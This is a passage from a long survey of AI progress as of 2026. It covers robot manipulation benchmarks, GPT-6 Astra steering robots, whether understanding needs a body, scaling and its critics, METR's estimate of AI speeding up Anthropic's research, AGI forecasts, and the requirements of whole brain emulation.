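Reliability is a large part of the remaining difficulty. When He and colleagues counted only the best result their system achieved from each starting arrangement, its success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The system had evidently completed most of the tasks at least once, but could not do so consistently.

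These systems are also narrow. The organisers supply 200 human demonstrations of every task in the contest. The model by He and colleagues has 17 additions trained for different groups of tasks, plus four more for picking up, placing, opening and closing. The model by Larchenko and colleagues cannot take requests for tasks beyond the contest's 100.

### Homes the robot has not seen

Robot developers have often tested their models in rooms very similar to those in the training data, as the company Physical Intelligence acknowledges. In September 2026, Figure ran a harder test, taking its humanoid robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends robots into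 strangers' homes empty-handed for the first time") reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. Without earlier training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, the same robot succeeded in only 9% of trials.

Figure ran this test itself and chose the chores, so 56% may not hold for other housework. The comparison with 9% is more informative because it suggests that robots improve with more data about people, which makes spending a billion dollars on films of chores seem more reasonable.

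Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a robot for which it had no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company says that experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on that robot. This comparison is fairer than one between a gripper and a human hand because the people and the model used the same robot, but the people would probably have improved with practice.

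University researchers have reported similar success rates for their own systems. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a 58% success rate on 12 tabletop tasks with real robots, compared with 27% for an older model from Physical Intelligence.

None of these robots is nearly as dexterous as an ordinary adult. Physical Intelligence mentions "Robot Olympics" challenges that include spreading peanut butter, putting a key in a lock and turning socks inside out. Robotics experts consider these tasks exceptionally hard, though most adults do them without thinking.

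### A general-purpose model at the controls

Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler approach and let GPT-6 Astra steer a robot directly, with no extra training for robots. Astra received pictures from three cameras and chose where the robot's hands should go next, while ordinary software worked out the joint angles. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The best of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5 scored less than 1% under the same conditions as Astra.

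The average hides enormous differences between tasks:

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Sort objects according to an instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

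Astra mostly did better on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do, and the robot models did better where the hard part was moving carefully. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because it received written task descriptions that the other models did not get.

Better software soon raised Astra's scores. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), its success rate rose from 86% to 100% at stacking blocks and from 4% to 34% at picking objects from a moving conveyor. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports an overall score of 81.9% on RoboDojo when Astra had studied the demonstrations and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

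A simulator makes this possible by pausing while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, and Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes. Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 BEHAVIOR tasks on which their own model did badly. Astra raised the average score, which includes partial credit, from 0.108 to 0.639. However, a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the events being simulated and cost tens of dollars.

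*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, 9 of 23 attempts to navigate and search for things, and none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. The samples are small, but the difference between placing objects and inserting a plug is too large to be luck. Speed also matters in the physical world, where things can change before a model responds. On a humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of the time thinking, and a single attempt to handle objects took more than an hour.

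The researchers then put Astra in a simulated flat where time kept running. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but did so about 90 seconds after the egg had set, when it had already charred. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often Astra fails at such tasks.

### Judging space from pictures

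Some of Astra's failures come from misinterpreting camera images. In one RoboDojo task, it had to hang mugs on a stand. One mug's handle overlapped the peg in the image, so Astra treated the mug as already hung, and the mug ended up on the table.

A flat picture doesn't show how far away an object is, since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. When Larchenko and colleagues had Astra estimate positions from pictures, the robot missed its grasps by centimetres, so they switched to measurements from a depth camera. But depth measurements aren't always enough. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, they did not improve Astra's success rate with the moving conveyor, which was 29% with them and 34% without.

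Older models struggled with more basic tasks. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 51% at locating objects and 24% at detecting them in household scenes. An open model with eight billion weights scored 78% and 74% after further training. This suggests that GPT-5's low scores came more from a lack of suitable training than from the lack of a special spatial faculty.

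Astra can also reason about space rather well. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the arm holding the flower blocked its own camera's view. Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. Human demonstrators seldom do this because they usually watch from where they are standing. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar move in their tests, though the instructions had suggested it.

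### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities. The AGI Society lists Waymo's crash-rate comparisons with human drivers among the established measures of AI outside text. Waymo's own research found that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Driving avoids much of what makes housework hard for robots. A car should touch nothing except the road, and its software mainly controls steering and speed, whereas a household robot must constantly touch things and coordinate two arms. Roads also have lanes and rules, and any car with cameras can record how people drive. By the company's figures, its cars are safer than human drivers, but they couldn't load a passenger's suitcase. This shows that AI can master a difficult physical task without being general, as Deep Blue mastered chess.

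### Does understanding need a body?

Some philosophers and roboticists think understanding requires physical experience. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, and nothing connects any of them to the world. On this view, a model trained only on text doesn't understand what an egg is.

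The argument is weaker against current models, which also learn from pictures. Skilled movement can't be essential to general intelligence, though perception may be. A person who becomes paralysed from the neck down loses most physical skill without becoming less intelligent. Defenders of embodiment can answer that this person first learned about the world with a working body, but children who have never been able to use their limbs also grow up to understand the world.

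Astra's results also count against the strong form of the argument. If models needed a body to understand words such as "stack" and "behind", a model trained mainly on text and images should not have beaten 40 robot models at following instructions. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI included robot data in the training data, which would weaken this evidence.

A more modest claim, that acting in the world teaches things that reading does not, is easier to defend. Astra left a refrigerator open because it was focused on the fruit, even though it would surely answer, if asked, that nobody should leave one open.

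### How the definition changes the gap

The definitions of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues leave out physical skills. Under these definitions, AGI doesn't require the ability to insert a plug, and AI looks much closer to AGI. But some of the robots' problems remain, because visual processing and speed are two of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. Misjudging where a mug is would still matter, and taking too long over an egg might too.

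OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is harder to apply. If value is measured by wages in a rich country, office work might make up most of it. If it is measured by the number of jobs worldwide, farming, building, cleaning and care count for far more. By that measure the gap is wide, because a system that succeeds in half of a few selected chores is still far from able to do a cleaner's job.

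If a definition of AGI requires machines to do most human jobs, the arrival of AGI depends partly on the price of motors and the strength of grippers, which have little to do with intelligence. Comparing AI with a person who controls the same robot avoids this problem. The roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them, and he blames the remaining trouble on control rather than hardware.

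By that standard, π0.7 has matched newcomers at folding T-shirts, if Physical Intelligence is right. The gap is much larger on the BEHAVIOR tasks. People steering the simulated robot took just under six minutes on average to demonstrate a task, while the best AI system had 50% more time and failed more than half of its attempts. The recordings don't show how often people failed before producing a good demonstration, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

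## Are present methods missing something, and when might the gap close?

In early 2025, most AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. AI has since improved very quickly, largely through extensions of those methods, but it still learns poorly on the job and lacks judgement in open-ended work. Forecasts for AGI's arrival run from the late 2020s to after 2050, and much of the spread comes from forecasters having different milestones in mind.

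In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. At that time, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and AI had settled none of the famous problems in mathematics. The survey is now a poor guide to what researchers would say after seeing GPT-6 Astra, although progress since then doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because the question was about AGI.

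"Current approaches" was also ambiguous. It could mean only training bigger models on more text, or it could include the reinforcement learning that had recently produced the first reasoning models. Training bigger models on more text would probably not have led to Astra on its own.

### More scale and more practice

The argument for scale rests on a pattern that Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. In the paper's experiments, ten times the computing power lowered the loss by about 11%. Developers could therefore predict how much a larger training run would improve the model's predictions, but not which new abilities it would gain.

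Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made a bolder argument on Patel's podcast in May 2025. They said that even if research stalled completely, companies could automate white-collar work with existing methods by collecting enough data on each kind of task.

They may be right, but the result would closely resemble the imaginary office system, which needed new training for each new kind of job. Many office tasks also lack the automatic checks that make reinforcement learning effective.

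Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show where their progress had come from. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the loss of its models in November, and Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's in December. The table combines these losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three very strong internal models").

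| Model | Loss after pretraining | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different test text, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

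*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training done after pretraining. Claims in 2024 that progress in text prediction had stalled were quite accurate for OpenAI, though the stall may have happened because reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve a model.

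Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measures this loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Another reason for caution, which Radar Digital notes in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is that improvement in OpenAI's scores on broad tests of ability did not accelerate nearly as much.

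Kaplan writes that the growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting ability out of the same compute. Enormous training runs contributed less to the renewed progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best in the world when they were released, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

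Researchers have been adding ideas all along, most of them too small or too secret for outsiders to notice, so the question "scale or new ideas?" is slightly misleading. The disagreement is about whether the remaining gaps need more ideas of that ordinary kind or something much larger.

### One or two missing ideas

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. Similarly, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to supply everything on their list except the ability to store memories.

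Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that research would matter more again. His main argument is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, which would explain why they can win contests and then reintroduce a bug they fixed a moment earlier.

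The events of 2026 fit this only partly. A model that had merely memorised techniques should not have been able to supply the main idea for the spanning-tree algorithm, and Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than most people. Astra's weaknesses are closer to what Sutskever describes, since it was not as good at research planning or charts as it was at checkable problems.

A missing idea can sometimes be found quickly. Reasoning models went from a research project to standard practice within about a year of OpenAI's first release in September 2024. But nobody can know in advance when a discovery will come. Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved during 2026, and by the autumn it had not been, even though several rich companies were working on it.

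### Starting from something else

Four well-known researchers think language models are the wrong foundation, or at least a poor one, but they disagree about what should replace them.

**Yann LeCun**, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. Predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. His proposed systems instead predict a simplified description of the next situation, and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in unfamiliar laboratories. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company,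 Advanced Machine Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

The best reply is that a model trained on enough text and pictures learns a world model anyway, because it needs one to predict well. Astra's success at tasks such as sorting objects and pushing a block into place supports this reply. But Astra also burnt an egg and failed to insert a plug, which supports LeCun, who would say that describing the world and predicting it moment by moment are different skills.

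**Gary Marcus** argues that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, the explicit rules and variables used in logic and ordinary programs. A program that adds two numbers works for any numbers, while a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on sums longer than those in the examples.

Developers have in a way taken this advice. Models now write and run code, and they use the proof-checker Lean, which is symbolic software. Marcus can fairly count this in his favour. But he expected symbols to be part of the reasoning system itself, whereas in current systems a neural network controls when these tools run, much as a person uses a calculator. After Astra's release he still held that no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

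Supporters of scale often cite **Rich Sutton**'s 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit more compute always end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton doesn't think language models are such a method. He told Patel in 2025 that they depend on a huge stock of human writing. In his view, they imitate what people say without having a goal in the world or finding out whether they were right, whereas animals learn from what happens to them.

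Reinforcement learning weakens this objection, since a model that tries to repair a program gets feedback when the tests fail. But the model learns this way only until its developers finish training it, and Sutton's company is trying to build agents that never stop learning.

**François Chollet** thinks that coping with novelty requires program search. He proposes that a system look for a short program that explains the few examples it has, using a neural network to decide which programs to try first. Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, works on this approach.

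The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence both for Chollet's idea and against the need for a new kind of system. Zeng and colleagues had their models write each game's rules as a program, which amounts to program search, but an ordinary language model did the searching. If program search turns out to be essential to AGI, language models can apparently learn to do it.

All four critics have identified a real weakness, and some version of each remedy has appeared in systems built around a language model, so developers are less likely to have to abandon the language model. These makeshift versions may not work as well as the full remedies would, and for learning from experience they clearly don't yet.

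### AI that speeds up AI research

Any missing ideas might come sooner if AI helps find them. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

If AI speeds up the research that improves it, whether progress explodes depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI has already doubled the speed of research, and doubling it again takes as much progress as researchers used to make in two years. At double speed, this takes one year. If the next doubling takes the same amount of progress, it needs only six months, and the one after that three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so something else would have to stop the process. But if each doubling takes twice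 as much progress as the last, each one takes a year, and progress would be extremely fast without exploding.

METR has produced the best outside evidence so far on how AI is affecting the pace of AI development. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

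The estimate depends mainly on AECI scores, which since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain that last result, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

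METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is very useful that an independent group, unpaid by Anthropic, saw the data and reached a definite conclusion, but this doesn't let others check that conclusion as publishing the data would.

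Not everyone at METR had expected this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review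 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Why twice the progress takes far more than twice the work

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra gives the reasoning in three steps.

1. A model's ability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Suppose algorithms supplied 60% of past growth and compute the other 40%. If growth in compute stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
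2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). With no extra compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is around tenfold.

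Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees surprisingly well. But self-reports are unreliable here. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

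The same reasoning explains why a large gain in one kind of work can produce a much smaller gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one input to that progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the second step. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's similar formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To make algorithms improve 2.7 times as fast, labour alone would have to rise about sixfold. If experimental compute has also doubled relative to its old trend, labour has to rise only about 3.4-fold. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half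 of the acceleration to AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not cover compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and the redactions make it hard to know what the company actually did. Even if he is right, the practical result is much the same for a company that can afford the chips. Whether he is right matters more for what happens next, because building chips and power stations takes longer than copying software.

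Kaplan's account supports the same conclusion. He regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, despite the modest size of Anthropic's training runs, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. An AI can generate ideas quickly, but running the experiments to test them still takes time.

Some algorithms also help only when there is plenty of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, researchers would get less from such discoveries than past trends suggest. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months at close to the scale they currently use.

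Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result would bring superintelligence within a year. That would require the acceleration to extend beyond well-defined tasks, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rejected their good ideas within hours and defended a bad one for days. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding comes from the kind of work that models already do well. A doubling of the present speed seems quite plausible. An explosion would require either AI that is much better at choosing what to try or enough compute that poor choices hardly matter.

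Companies may also slow down on purpose. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is negligible on the scale of these forecasts, but longer delays could follow, and few forecasters state their assumptions about such delays.

### Forecasts and what they are about

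Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted in April and May, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Under the survey's demanding standard for AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected date is 2050.

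Accounts of this result often leave out the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, which works out to about 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25). A footnote in the same report describes the milestone differently, as AI that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists who had that version in mind would reasonably give later dates.

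The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group moved its dates slightly closer again later in 2026.

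In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic asked its staff and the American public about a different milestone, AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery. Users of Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting money, have long predicted when a system will pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with expert judges and the assembly of a complicated model car. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023.

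| Who | When asked | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Khoja | 2025 | Public model scores over 95% on the ten abilities | 50% chance by end of 2028 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
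| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | Capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | Capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2025 | Passes four tests, one of them physical | About 2031 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
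| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The same experts who expected reliable eight-hour software work by 2030 did not expect AGI until 2050. That 20-year difference is much larger than the two or three years between their forecasts and those of superforecasters. Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 therefore don't contradict each other, although Kokotajlo would surely expect a much shorter delay between automated coding and AGI.

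The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the milestone it asks about. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would also be able to do every occupation, yet researchers in the 2023 survey put the second milestone 69 years after the first. People evidently don't work out their dates from a consistent view of the future, so the exact year in any such survey deserves little weight.

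Different definitions don't fully explain why forecasts differ. Anthropic's staff and the public gave very different answers to the same question. They largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the speed of progress. The median expert's uncertainty about AGI is wider still, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065.

*METR Time Horizons* helps sort these disagreements. The length of tasks that AI can do has been doubling every few months, so at least one of three things must be true: AI will master the benchmarks without becoming an AGI, the trend will soon slow down, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The trend did not slow down in 2026, so the case against AGI in the late 2020s now depends more on the first possibility. AI's poor results on messy office work are the best reason to believe it.

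### The record of past predictions

Early researchers often predicted correctly what machines would do but were badly wrong about when. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took 39 years and the theorem took longer. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", and in 1970 Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

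Optimists have repeatedly expected AI to advance faster than it has. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made, and that experts did no better than amateurs.

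Predictions of a barrier have been no more accurate. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might be too bored to play. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without general intelligence. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table moves the object on it, because nobody writes this down. OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer such questions by spring 2023.

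Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, is the most famous of these and deserves a fairer hearing than it usually gets. He suggested that the field might already be near diminishing returns, and that larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

He was wrong about the wall. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that same summer, and models have since become far better at reasoning and common sense. Truthfulness is still a problem, since some of the best models often guess when they don't know the answer. His remedy also holds up better than his headline, because models now use proof-checkers and code in their best work. His defenders can add that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, but that came too late to justify the article, and developers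 soon found another way to improve their models.

Recent short-term forecasts have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the ratio between Astra's two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is already about seven hours, close to what the experts expected in 2030.

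Yet over nine months of rapid progress, the panel's average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The experts may have been right not to overreact. Simon and Minsky also saw machines improve quickly, and they assumed that the remaining problems would resemble the ones they had just solved. But anyone who now expects the gap to close after 2050 should be able to name an ability that AI will still lack in the 2040s. Learning on the job is the best candidate, but it would be surprising if thousands of well-funded researchers, helped by AI, needed another 25 years to solve it.

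## What would mind uploading require, and how far has it got?

Mind uploading aims to copy a particular person's mind, including their memories, to a computer. A machine could match people at every cognitive task without having any particular person's memories. The usual proposal for uploading is whole brain emulation, measuring a brain's structure in great detail and building a computer model that works the same way. By late 2026, researchers had complete wiring maps for worms and fruit flies, but no model built from them could learn and remember as the animal does. The largest finely imaged sample of human brain was less than a millionth of the whole.

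### Imitating a person and emulating a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a chatbot trained on a diary to explain the difference between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also reproduce the processes inside the brain that lead to them, down to some chosen level of detail. The chatbot can sound a lot like the person who wrote the diary, but it is not an upload. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or be able to report that it didn't.

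A diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 60 years would produce about 11 million words, or roughly 65 megabytes of text. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Storing a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 200,000 times as much. Much of that detail may have nothing to do with who a person is, but probably more than one part in 200,000 does.

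### From a brain to a running model

Whole brain emulation would involve roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians pump in chemicals that fix its structure in place, then cool it for storage.
2. Image it finely enough to see every synapse. The standard method is to cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each with an electron microscope. Each pixel covers about 10 nanometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a hair.
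3. Reconstruct the connectome, the map of all the neurons and the connections between them. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Supply the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs and by which its connections change. Much of this information has to come from living brains.
5. Run the model with a real or simulated body, so that it has something to sense and something to control.
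6. Check it against the original, by comparing both its behaviour and the activity of its neurons.

Imaging destroys the brain, so researchers have to make all the recordings they need for the last step beforehand.

Preservation loses some information. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, describe aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which keeps the connectome and probably the positions of most proteins. But it stops all brain activity, and the brain's electrical and chemical gradients dissipate. This may not matter for long-term memories, since patients keep their old memories after operations in which surgeons cool them until the brain's electrical activity stops. An upload might still lack memories of the last few minutes before the procedure.

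### How much detail is enough?

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that set out the levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated. For each level, they estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year for $1 million |
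|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Currents in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Amounts of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Proteome | Amounts of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | How groups of proteins change state | 10^27 | 2052 |
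| Distribution of complexes | Where those groups are in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 2111 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10^28 depending on the level of detail, and researchers don't yet know which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues think the only way to find out is to add details to models of small animals and see which additions improve the match with the real animals.

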